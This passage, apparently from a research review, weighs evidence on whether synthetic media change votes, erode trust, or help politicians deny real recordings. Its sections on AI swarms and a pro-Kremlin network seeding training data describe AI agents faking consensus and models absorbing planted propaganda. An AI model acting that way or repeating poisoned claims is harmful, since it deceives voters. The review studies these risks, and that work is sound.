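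Tay and colleagues cite research on American cable television as evidence that such content changes behaviour. A channel's position in the line-up affects how many people watch it, and that position varies more or less at random from place to place. Researchers used this variation to show that exposure to unreliable news reduced social distancing early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

The vaccine stories on Facebook also support the critics, since the unflagged ones did most of the harm. However, an editor can put a misleading headline on an accurate story without AI. The wider definition raises the estimated harm from bad information, but it raises the forecast for synthetic media only if AI increases the amount of misleading content that people see.

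### When the control group changes too

A randomised experiment cannot detect a change that happens to the treatment and control groups alike. Suppose half the voters in a town support the mayor, and researchers show a forged recording of the mayor to 500 of 1,000 residents. That week the local radio station plays the recording and the whole town argues about it. Afterwards, 44% of the treatment group and 45% of the control group support the mayor. The estimated effect is one point, although support for the mayor has fallen by more than five points.

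The same thing happens if parties change their policies, editors start covering different subjects or people become more hostile to their opponents. The control group lives in the changed society too. Felix Simon worries about a change of this kind in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, arguing that AI is unlikely to change election results soon but could steadily wear down trust in institutions.

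Researchers can detect some of these effects by randomising whole places instead of individuals. Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues did this in 128 Mexican municipalities during the 2018 local elections, as reported in *Mass Political Information on Social Media*. In the last week of the campaign, a non-partisan organisation, Borde Político, ran 26-second Facebook video ads telling people how much irregular spending federal auditors had found in their municipality. The researchers randomly assigned the ads to target none, 20% or 80% of each municipality's electorate, then randomly chose which neighbourhoods to target.

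| Share of the electorate targeted | Gain for mayors' parties with clean or nearly clean audits, targeted areas | Gain in untargeted areas of the same municipality |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 to 3 points | About zero |
| 80% | 7 to 8 points | Almost as large |

Someone who compared only the neighbourhoods inside the heavily targeted municipalities would have concluded that the ads did almost nothing. Only about 15% of targeted adults watched even three seconds of an ad, so most of the effect must have come indirectly. The effects were larger where more residents were Facebook friends with each other, and the researchers found no sign that politicians or the media had responded, so voters probably passed the news on to each other.

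The Mexican ads differ from a deepfake in that they gave true information, from a non-partisan source, about local politicians. They also helped honest mayors much more clearly than they hurt dishonest ones, whose parties lost no statistically significant share of the vote. A fake scandal is an accusation, so it resembles the ads about dishonest mayors.

Spillovers can also shrink an effect. Rivals reply and journalists investigate, so a one-point gain in an experiment may disappear in a real campaign. Budak and colleagues think the total effect of social media on society is probably impossible to measure, as it is for television, because no comparable society exists without it. The best available substitute for that comparison is a case like Fox News, which reached some towns before others and moved the total vote by only about half a point. Releasing deepfakes in randomly chosen towns would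 be unethical, but campaigns could vary how heavily they run AI-made ads in different areas and publish the results.

### Slow effects and missing information

Persuasion might also accumulate over years, but no experiment has lasted long enough to test this. The evidence from shorter periods, including the eight weeks with a covert chatbot, is against it.

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, found another way an effect can last. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and 4,965 of them completed the study. After about seven weeks, people who switched to the algorithm held positions on policies and current events that were 0.12 SD more conservative than those of people who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not cause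 a comparable shift in the other direction.

This seems to be because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram is therefore less reassuring, because it only switched the algorithm off. Any effect of years of using the algorithm would already have been present in both groups.

The 0.12 SD effect in the X study comes from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed. Only a quarter of participants had, and they may differ from everyone else. Switching feeds in either direction didn't change which party people identified with, so the effect on votes may be much smaller than the effect on opinions.

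Users who switched to the algorithm were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Most persuasion experiments would miss this because they ask people whether they agree with a statement, not how much the subject matters to them.

Experiments have even more trouble measuring the effects of information that people never receive. X's algorithm pushed posts by traditional media down the feed. Some governments go much further. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw report that more than 120 journalists have been arrested or imprisoned since 2016 under laws supposedly aimed at misinformation. Such arrests can frighten other journalists out of writing stories, and a survey experiment can't measure the effect of a story that was never written.

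### Who controls the source

Controlling a source of information can have a much larger effect than adding a message to it. Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez (2026, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*) expect AI to have little lasting effect on mass opinion, partly because most people will still consume very little political news. They expect larger effects where AI lets actors with few resources produce propaganda and monitor people, and where a state that controls the development of AI builds its preferred account of events into the technology.

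The covert chatbot's small effect is weak evidence against this concern because its users had access to other sources, whereas a government could slant answers on every subject and block those sources.

A company's control over a platform raises a similar problem. The X experiment showed that a company can change opinions by choosing which posts people see, without writing any. The algorithm was promoting conservative content at the time, more than six months after Elon Musk bought the platform. The experiment does not show that Musk ordered this, because an earlier study had found a tilt towards right-wing content when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, under different owners.

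Outsiders may be able to influence a chatbot without controlling it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that copies articles across hundreds of websites with very few human visitors. It seems to be aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models. The network shows what its operators want, but they succeed only if models absorb the stories and repeat them to users. The risk grows if chatbots become a main source of news.

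Competition is the best protection in open societies, because people can switch to another chatbot and outsiders can test chatbots by asking them all the same questions. Researchers could learn most from countries where a government replaces foreign chatbots with its own, if they could measure opinions before and after the change.

### Places with few experiments

Most of the evidence for weak persuasion comes from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false and extremist content, partly because platforms do less to remove it there. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but only 13% of that time went to countries other than the United States. In 2021 Facebook was available in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in only 70.

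Low internet use limits the direct reach of synthetic media in some of these countries. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, report that 36% of people in Africa were online in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and that radio was the most widely used source of news in 38 African countries. But those online include journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders, and what they read spreads through radio talk shows and conversation. Someone who hears a falsehood on the radio may have no clue that a machine wrote it, and may never see a fact-check posted online.

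Conditions also vary widely within Africa. In Mali, many domestic and foreign groups compete to influence a public with few trusted gatekeepers, while in Ethiopia the state organises much of the online influence. Both accounts come from case studies, which explain how harm could happen but do not measure how many people change their minds.

Not all the experiments from poorer countries found large effects. According to Enríquez and colleagues, small campaigns that informed voters about politicians' performance have often had little effect. A campaign in rural Benin reached only 4.5% of people even where it was most intense, and information about politicians worked no better there than where the campaign was less intense. The contrast with Mexico suggests that reach explains some of the difference between countries, though not necessarily most of it.

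### Accounts that imitate a crowd

Some researchers think AI could make possible a kind of propaganda that did not exist before. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses and operate across platforms with little human supervision. The danger is that a swarm could create a false consensus. A reader who sees twenty comments expressing the same view cannot tell whether twenty strangers reached it independently or one operator wrote them all. The first would be some evidence for the view, but the second would be hardly more evidence than a single comment.

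The experiments in earlier sections mostly tested one message or one chatbot, so they provide little evidence about the effect of several working together. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) describes a small test in which 94 people discussed social topics with one, three or five AI agents. Groups of agents shifted opinions more than a single agent did, but five had no more influence than three.

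Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied influence that involved no attempt to persuade. Over 40 rounds, 127 people in China described an abstract shape to randomly chosen partners, some of which were AI agents. In groups with at least one-third agents, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. With one-third agents, about 61% of the words the group settled on came from the agents. But there was less agreement within groups that had one-third or one-half agents than within all-human groups, so at those levels the agents hindered consensus overall.

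People have no political loyalties about shapes, and a third is a very large share of participants. A propagandist could reach that share in a small discussion group, but hardly across a national platform. The closest precedent is the Russian operation on Twitter, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that the operation also aimed to spread distrust and that human operators were slow and expensive. They present their predictions as conditional.

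As of October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were operating at scale. They expect to see teams of people using AI before such swarms. Researchers could usefully test the effect of swarms by putting volunteers on an experimental social network, varying the share of AI accounts that argue for one side of a real political issue, and measuring opinions again weeks later.

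### Choosing comparable past cases

These disputes all affect which past cases a forecaster should use as a base rate. A network of AI accounts has several plausible precedents, and they lead to very different forecasts.

| Past case | What happened | How it differs from AI accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Late campaign messages in a presidential race | 0 to 0.5 points among recipients | The campaign usually acts openly |
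| Russian accounts on Twitter, 2016 | No detectable effect on opinions or turnout | People ran the accounts, more slowly and at greater cost |
| Arrival of Fox News | 0.4 to 0.7 points of the total vote | Viewers chose a channel they knew |
| Facebook ads in Mexico | 7 to 8 points for parties with clean audits, in heavily targeted areas | True information from a non-partisan source |
| Hate radio in Rwanda | More militia violence, with indirect effects at least as large as direct ones | A broadcaster inciting violence in a country close to genocide |

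The most likely effect can be a poor guide to how much preparation is worthwhile when a much larger effect is possible. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI accounts work like ordinary campaign messages and move the vote by 0.1 points, and a 5% chance that they move it by 5 points. The expected shift is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 5, or about 0.35 points, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the unlikely case.

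This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can make a feared harm dominate the average by assuming a large enough effect. A forecaster should first ask why the effect was large in the past case. In Mexico, the ads saturated a community with news that people had reason to trust. The Mexican result should count for very little in forecasting the effect of a network of AI accounts that lacks both features.

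### Which objections have the most support

The ranking below runs from the best-supported objection to the weakest.

| Objection | Support | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments miss effects that spread to the control group | A large field experiment and the spread of Fox News | Raise it for messages that saturate a community |
| Control of a source matters more than any single message | A good experiment on X, but nothing comparable on state chatbots | Make a separate forecast where one owner or government dominates |
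| Most experiments are American or European | The gap is certain, but its direction is not | Widen the range elsewhere |
| Heavy consumers matter more than the average voter | Excellent data on exposure, little on what people then do | Forecast violence separately from votes |
| Effects accumulate over years | Indirect evidence from X, and none from eight weeks of covert chat | Raise it slightly |
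| AI accounts can imitate a crowd | Small laboratory studies | Include it as an unlikely case with a large effect |

The best-supported objections apply to radio, television and ordinary social media as much as to AI. They suggest that propaganda can do more than campaign experiments indicate, but they raise the forecast of harm from synthetic media only where AI lets someone saturate a community with propaganda or control its news when they previously could not.

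## Do synthetic media leave people unsure what is real?

A deepfake can leave someone less sure what to believe without changing their political opinions. Researchers studying this harm often treat failing to spot a fake, doubting a genuine recording, and trusting the news less as a single outcome, but any of these can happen without the others. For example, a viewer who believes everything will miss every fake but won't doubt genuine recordings or lose trust in the news.

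In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people judged real videos correctly 79% of the time and deepfakes 72% of the time, but they were equally confident about both. Many of those who misjudged a deepfake probably did not feel unsure.

### Discernment and general scepticism

A warning about deepfakes can improve people's discernment and still leave them with fewer correct beliefs. Suppose a person sees 90 real clips and 10 fake ones, then sees a similar set after a warning.

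| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Real clips believed, out of 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Fakes believed, out of 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Correct judgements, out of 100 | 86 | 79 |

Suppose a person who sees 90 real clips and 10 fakes becomes more skeptical, so the share of real clips they believe falls from 90% to 80% and the share of fakes they believe falls from 50% to 30%. They lose nine true beliefs to avoid two false ones. Yet their discernment, the gap between those two shares, rises from 40 points to 50.

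The warning increases the number of correct judgements only if more than a third of the clips are fake. In an experiment with 50 real clips and 50 fakes, it would raise that number from 70 to 75, and the researchers would probably recommend it. But ordinary news contains a far smaller share of fakes. Believing a fake can do more damage than rejecting a real clip, but here it would have to do four and a half times as much to justify the warning.

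Early experiments suggested that doubt might be a larger problem than false belief. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British people a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw a short clip, and others saw the full video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice. Only about one in six believed that Obama had said it, but about a third did not know. Those who saw a clip without the reveal were more often unsure than those who saw the full video, and people who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Everyone watched some version of the video, so the study does not show how many people would have answered "don't know" without seeing it.

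John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow then tested general warnings in two online experiments, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). The warnings did not help people identify manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to call real ones fake. Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment later found a pattern closer to the invented example. Their general reminder reduced the fake confession's credibility twice as much as the real one's, but for someone who sees nine real videos for every fake, the real videos would lose more credibility in total.

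### How well people spot fakes now

In two large reviews, people's accuracy at spotting deepfakes was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, so their unaided judgment is of little practical use. *As good as chance* pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that people identified deepfakes 55.5% of the time, with a plausible range of 49% to 62%. They did best with audio (62%) and worst with text (52%). *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces and found 56.1% accuracy, with better results on real faces than on fake ones. Stockner and colleagues describe their result as better than chance, while the larger review describes its almost identical result as chance-level.

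Both reviews include many fakes from older software, so they probably overstate how well people do against current generators. In 2024, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* reported that viewers caught 83% of fake speeches that used an actor's voice but 72% of those that used a computer-generated voice. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) tested 87 people on silent clips, including some that Google's Veo 3 generated from written descriptions. For *DF26*, an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips of people speaking. The fakes came from seven current generators and from older collections.

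| Test | Real clips believed | Fakes believed | Discernment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speeches, actor's voice | 86% | 17% | 69 |
| Political speeches, computer-generated voice | 86% | 28% | 58 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3 | 64% | 57% | 7 |
| *DF26*, a collection of older face manipulations | 76% | 26% | 50 |
| *DF26*, current generators | 76% | 47% | 29 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because the same people judged both sets. Participants' discernment was about two-fifths lower for fakes from newer generators. The test cannot show whether better fakes make people doubt genuine clips, because everyone saw the old and new fakes mixed together.

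Detection rates varied widely between generators. Viewers caught 77% of the fakes from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25% of those LTX 2.3 made from a still picture. They also wrongly called 24% of the real clips fake. People should call a fake with no visible clues fake about as often as they call a real clip fake, so the LTX clips seem to have been indistinguishable from real footage. As other generators reach that level, the share of fakes that people catch in tests like this one should fall towards a quarter.

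People also doubt real footage more when it shows certain subjects. Sarfraz and colleagues found that viewers called about half of the real nature clips AI-made. But asking people whether a clip is real or AI-generated makes them suspicious in a way they seldom are while scrolling. When nobody had raised the possibility of a fake, viewers of the bribery video believed the deepfake almost as readily as the real footage. Detection tests therefore probably overstate both how many fakes people catch in daily life and how many real clips they doubt. Many tests also leave out the sound, which may remove useful clues.

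Training and other aids improve detection a little. Feedback, software assistance and similar aids raised accuracy to about 65% in the larger review, and accuracy reached 62% in the experiments that tried to improve detection of fake faces. Lessons that point out particular flaws, such as odd hands or teeth, soon go out of date, and Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, describe that approach as largely ineffective.

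### A newspaper teaches its readers to doubt

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when people learn how convincing fakes have become. It reports a field experiment with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. In late February and early March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and 1% of visitors to its website by pop-up, to take a short quiz. The 17,199 people who took part got one of two quizzes at random.

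One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked whether AI had made the left picture, the right, both or neither. The other showed real photographs and asked which countries they were taken in. Both took about four minutes, so any difference in later behaviour should come from the lesson about AI and not from enjoying a quiz. People answered 88% of the country questions correctly but only 28% of the AI questions, where guessing would give 25%. About 2% got all three AI questions right.

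The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 SD. It lowered trust in each of six outlets and platforms by 0.04 to 0.07 SD, and in the 2025 working paper by Campante, Durante and colleagues, trust in news overall fell by 0.1 SD. These falls in trust were small. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by 0.02 points from an average of about 2.9. In SDs, that was about as large as the fall for Instagram, which readers had trusted far less. In their answers, at least, readers became more sceptical of all six outlets and platforms instead of more discerning.

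Their behaviour was more selective. In the three days after the quiz, people who had taken the AI version visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the control group. From the sixth day onwards the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Five months later about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, against about 4% of the control group. The researchers could track only about 6,000 people, so the gap amounts to fewer than 40 cancellations, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

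Campante and colleagues explain this by comparing the newspaper with its alternatives. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that fakes cut the share of reliable items from 95% to 92% in a careful newspaper and from 70% to 50% on social media. A reader has reason to trust the newspaper slightly less, but its advantage over social media has grown from 25 points to 42, so it is more worth reading. People can therefore trust an outlet less and use it more. Barry Scannell did this on a small scale when he went to RTÉ's own website because of the Connolly video.

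The explanation requires people to have a source they trust. Of those who took the quizzes, 94% were subscribers and nearly half were 60 or older. Only heavy readers visited more. Someone who trusts no newspaper may react to the same lesson by giving up on news. The readers did not say they would pay more for the paper, so the evidence that they valued it more comes from visits and cancellations.

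The effect on attitudes does not seem to last. A February 2026 survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no effect on concern or trust. In autumn 2025 the same researchers started a larger trial with about 150,000 subscribers, a third of whom received an article and quiz on spotting deepfake videos. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), the trial's registration, lists browsing and subscriptions as the main outcomes. Neither outcome measures whether the lesson made readers better at telling real videos from fakes.

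AI images in the news may affect readers less than a lesson about such images does. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average, and many could not later remember where the picture had come from.

### Asking a machine

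People who can't judge a picture themselves can ask a chatbot, but chatbots often give the wrong answer. In a case described in NDTV's *When AI tries to identify AI*, people searching for Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, asked Google's AI search tool about an image of him in Portugal. The tool said the image was authentic, but fact-checkers traced it to its creator, who had made it with Google's own AI.

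The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested six popular chatbots more systematically between February and August 2026. Its researchers first posed as people who believed election conspiracy theories, such as claims that voting machines were rigged. All six chatbots rejected the theories even when pressed, but half of their responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

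The researchers then used AI tools to make fake evidence, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. They gave these items to the chatbots and asked whether they were real. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix that some chatbots linked the fakes to real events or credited them to real photographers. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had found similar failures with video. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) report in *AI Fools Itself* that three leading chatbots failed to recognise clips from OpenAI's Sora in 78% to 95% of prompts when the clips had no watermark.

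In August 2026 a California law began to require large AI companies to put hidden labels in the images their tools make. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots do not look for these labels. Norden named Google's Gemini as an exception because, after the law took effect, it read the labels and became more cautious when it found none. One company's tools don't have to be able to read another's labels. The law also requires companies to offer public detection tools. Indicator tested thirteen companies' tools and concluded in *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* that they need work.

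Detection software can also make people doubt authentic content. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five tools on authentic images. Overall, the tools labeled 13% of the images AI-made, and the worst tool labeled 40% that way. If a tool caught every fake but wrongly flagged 13% of real pictures, someone who checked 90 real pictures and 10 fakes would see about 22 flagged, about 12 of them real. Most users would not know that a flagged picture was more likely to be real than fake.

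Better software may reduce these errors for a while. Nine research detectors, all trained on older fakes, mostly did little better than guessing on the *DF26* videos. Retraining one of them on clips from a single newer generator greatly improved its results on three commercial generators but did not help with Kling 3.0.

### Confusion during fast-moving events

Confusion should be worst in the first hours of a war, disaster or scandal, before reporters have checked anything. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who used one of those tools to check the story could have become more convinced that it was true.

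Chatbots can still get a false story wrong after a correction is published. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false stories before and after publishing articles that debunked them. When asked about one set of AI-made images of the Earth, Grok and one version of Gemini used the charity's article to give the right answer, but two other versions of Gemini were still wrong. Google disputes the charity's method.

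These cases show what chatbots answered, but not how many people believed them. The Iran war was an obvious opportunity to measure public confusion, but there appears to be no published survey that asked people to judge both real and fabricated footage from it. A useful survey would question the same people in the first days of the war and again two weeks later. If they doubted real footage at first but accepted it later, the confusion would be temporary, but still serious for anyone deciding that week whether to flee a city or how to vote.

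### Forecasting confusion

Falling trust in news is poor evidence that AI is confusing people, because much of the fall came before deepfakes. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 32% in 2016, the year before the word "deepfake" appeared, and was 28% in 2025. Across the dozens of countries the Reuters Institute surveys, trust in news stayed at about 40% from 2023 to 2025, as AI-made images became common. AI could have lowered trust while something else raised it, but the trend alone cannot show that.

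In experiments, showing participants for four minutes that people cannot recognise fakes lowered their trust by 0.1 SD or less, with no sign of an effect a year later. A forecast should therefore start by assuming that any single fake has almost no effect on general trust. Repeated news about fakes might have a larger effect, because people would be reminded before they forgot, but nobody has tested this.

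A forecast of doubt about real content can use the same method as a forecast of votes. Suppose a public campaign warns a country about deepfakes and reaches 20% of adults. If the warning lowers their belief in genuine clips by 10 points, as in the earlier example, and half of that drop remains after a month, average belief would then be one point lower (0.2 × 10 × 0.5). That national drop is small, but the drop would be much larger for one disputed recording that everybody is watching at the time of the warning.

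Detection is easier to forecast. Unaided viewers will probably miss most fakes from the best generators, and detection tools will keep falling behind whenever a new generator appears. Researchers could detect a rise in doubt by asking new groups of people each year to judge the same real clips, mixed with the same share of fakes. In *DF26*, viewers wrongly called about a quarter of real clips fake. If that figure rose to a third by 2028, it would be much stronger evidence that synthetic media are making people doubt what is real than any poll on trust in the news.

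## Can politicians escape true accusations by calling the evidence fake?

A politician caught on tape can call the tape a fake even if nobody has ever made a fake of that politician. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) call the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. They argue that people who know software can fabricate convincing video will also doubt genuine video, and that a guilty person can exploit this doubt. The dividend therefore grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger.

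Chesney and Citron also described a riskier tactic, in which the accused person produces a deepfake that seems to contradict the accusation. It works best where no journalist or expert will check the footage.

Public figures were dismissing real evidence as fake before AI made fakes easy to produce. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes how Spain's foreign minister dismissed pictures of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos" in 2017. The same year an American mayor, Jim Fouts, called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic.

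### How much doubt a denial creates

A denial is weak evidence that a recording is fake, because guilty politicians usually deny accusations just as innocent ones do. Suppose that viewers initially think a recording is 95% likely to be real, and that 90% of guilty politicians and all innocent ones would deny it. Out of 1,000 such recordings, 950 would be real and 50 fake. Politicians would deny 855 of the real ones and all 50 fakes. Of those 905 denials, 855 would be lies, so after a denial viewers should still be about 94% sure that the recording is real.

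If fakes seem common, viewers might be 80% sure that an accused politician is guilty before hearing a denial. Out of 1,000 accused politicians, 720 of the 800 guilty ones and all 200 innocent ones then deny the accusation, so viewers should end up about 78% sure. The denial lowers their belief by about two points, compared with less than one point when fakes seem rare. The belief that fakes are common lowers it by 15 points.

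| Belief that the recording is real, before any reply | After a denial | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 100% |
| 80% | 78% | 100% |
| 50% | 47% | 100% |

Every innocent politician denies the accusation here, so silence amounts to a confession. By denying it instead of staying silent, a guilty politician keeps viewers' belief in the accusation about 6 points lower if they start out 95% sure it is true, and 22 points lower if they start out 80% sure. Real voters often fail to notice that a politician has said nothing, so the true gain is probably smaller. That gain still explains why politicians issue denials that convince almost nobody.

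A denial is more persuasive where guilty politicians often admit guilt. If half of guilty politicians and all innocent ones denied accusations, a denial would lower viewers' belief in guilt from 80% to 67%. By the same logic, a politician known for denying everything should gain the least.

Barari and colleagues found that people often mistake a real video for a deepfake when it shows a politician from their own party in a scandal. They do this without prompting, and a denial gives supporters a reason to stay loyal.

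### What the experiments found

Schiff and colleagues tested the tactic on 15,287 Americans in five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which a politician made an offensive or embarrassing remark, usually about race, ethnicity or gender. The experiments used four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had all left politics, so the research could not affect an election.

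In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no reply or one of two replies the researchers had written. One reply cast doubt on the facts by stressing how hard it is to know what is true among so much misleading information. The other rallied supporters by blaming the politician's opponents for the story. Afterwards, participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four answers.

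| Evidence | Reply | Gain in support over no reply |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | Casting doubt | 0.17 SD |
| Text, four experiments combined | Rallying supporters | 0.21 SD |
| Video, February 2021 | Either | None detectable |
| Video, November 2022 | Casting doubt | None detectable |
| Video, November 2022 | Rallying supporters | 0.14 SD |

In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either denial. By the rule of thumb of 40 percentage points per SD, an effect of 0.2 SD is about eight points, roughly ten times that of the average presidential ad. But many participants probably knew little about these former politicians beyond the scandal they had just read about, and messages about unfamiliar candidates usually have large effects.

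The denials also worked across party lines. The denial aimed at rallying supporters raised the politician's support by 0.28 SD in their own party and 0.17 SD in the opposing party. Neither denial changed general trust in the media.

The effect on belief was less consistent. In the last experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Of those who saw no reply, 44% agreed, compared with 36% and 35% in the two groups that saw a denial. Three earlier experiments asked a vaguer question and found no clear change. The drop from 44% to 36% is larger than the calculation above would produce, and is roughly what we would expect if people assumed that only about 70% of guilty politicians deny.

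### Apologies and plain denials

One of the five experiments, with 2,996 people, compared claiming misinformation with apologising and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Claiming misinformation gained 0.10 SD more support than apologising, but only 0.06 SD more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That second gap is the best available estimate of what the spread of fakes has added, because politicians could already issue plain denials before. It is about two points and may be zero. Schiff and colleagues point out that the estimate could also be too low, since plain denials may work better on an audience that already doubts the news.

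In another of the experiments, the denial gained the politician 0.08 SD, but the gain disappeared when participants also read a fact-check rejecting the denial. Outside a survey, the fact-check would arrive later and reach fewer people.

### Does video still protect the truth?

The weak results for video suggest that people found footage too convincing to deny. That protection may not last, because it depends on people believing that video is hard to fake. In the February 2021 experiment, 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes. By November 2022, that share had fallen to 8%, and one of the two denials had begun to work against video. But the later experiment took place just after an election, when party loyalty runs high, so growing awareness is only one possible explanation for the change.

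A newer experiment supports the same conclusion but has a serious gap. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an online study run in Germany in early 2024. The 182 participants saw genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

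Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated. But an apology confirms the accusation, and Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw the video without a reply, so the 1.22 points may reflect the harm from confessing more than the benefit of lying. They attribute only about a sixth of the difference to viewers believing the footage was fake.

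Even after the apology, people who had watched one of the two videos were, on average, undecided about whether it was manipulated, which fits the calculation well. But the sample was mostly students who had never heard of the politicians, and the question itself may have made them suspicious. Forecasters most need a test with current politicians, recent AI tools and a group that sees no reply, but nobody appears to have published one.

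### Did real denials work?

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at her rally at a Detroit airport. Thousands of people had been there and several news organisations had filmed the crowd from different angles, so the claim was disproved within a day. Nobody seems to have measured how many of his supporters believed it. He was also trying to discredit a rival's success rather than escape a scandal of his own, so the case is weak evidence about whether politicians can avoid accountability this way.

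A year later, reporters asked Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. He suggested it was AI-generated, although his press office had already explained it as maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI. His denial of the video failed too, and little depended on it, but the remark shows that he understood the tactic.

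A Sudanese case is closer to what Chesney and Citron imagined. In June 2023 someone leaked a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others discussing the 2018 revolution in terms that angered many people. In July Ardol posted a statement calling it AI-generated and arguing that anyone could clone his voice from public samples. Investigations found the recording authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked comments under the statement and found distrust of him in 91.4% and acceptance of his claim in 1.9%.

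The denial failed with those commenters, but people who comment on a politician's post are not a representative sample of the public. The commenters' most common reason for rejecting the denial was that AI could not produce such a conversation, with its overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. That argument was sensible in 2023, but better voice generators have since weakened it, so the same denial might work better today.

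On 21 October 2026, four days after serious riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. He did not say which images he meant (Popular AI, 2026, *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*). Some may well have been fake, so this was not necessarily a false denial. Such a vague claim is impossible to refute, and it can cast doubt on genuine footage without the speaker lying about a particular clip. No one appears to have measured how the accusation affected what French people believed.

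Doubt about real footage can also hurt the person in it. During the war with Iran in 2026, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to disprove rumours that he was dead. The Greek journalist Βλαχάκης (2026) reports in *«Είναι AI»* that the rumours had been fuelled by an earlier press conference, where a trick of the light seemed to give Netanyahu a sixth finger. In the café he held up both hands so that viewers could count his fingers. The video was genuine, but many people still called it AI-made, and one detection tool rated it 96.9% likely to be.

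Schiff and colleagues describe how the allegation that a video showing Gabon's president in good health was a deepfake helped to provoke a failed military coup. His opponents gained from the doubt. Armed officers acted on it, so its effect on average opinion hardly mattered.

### In court

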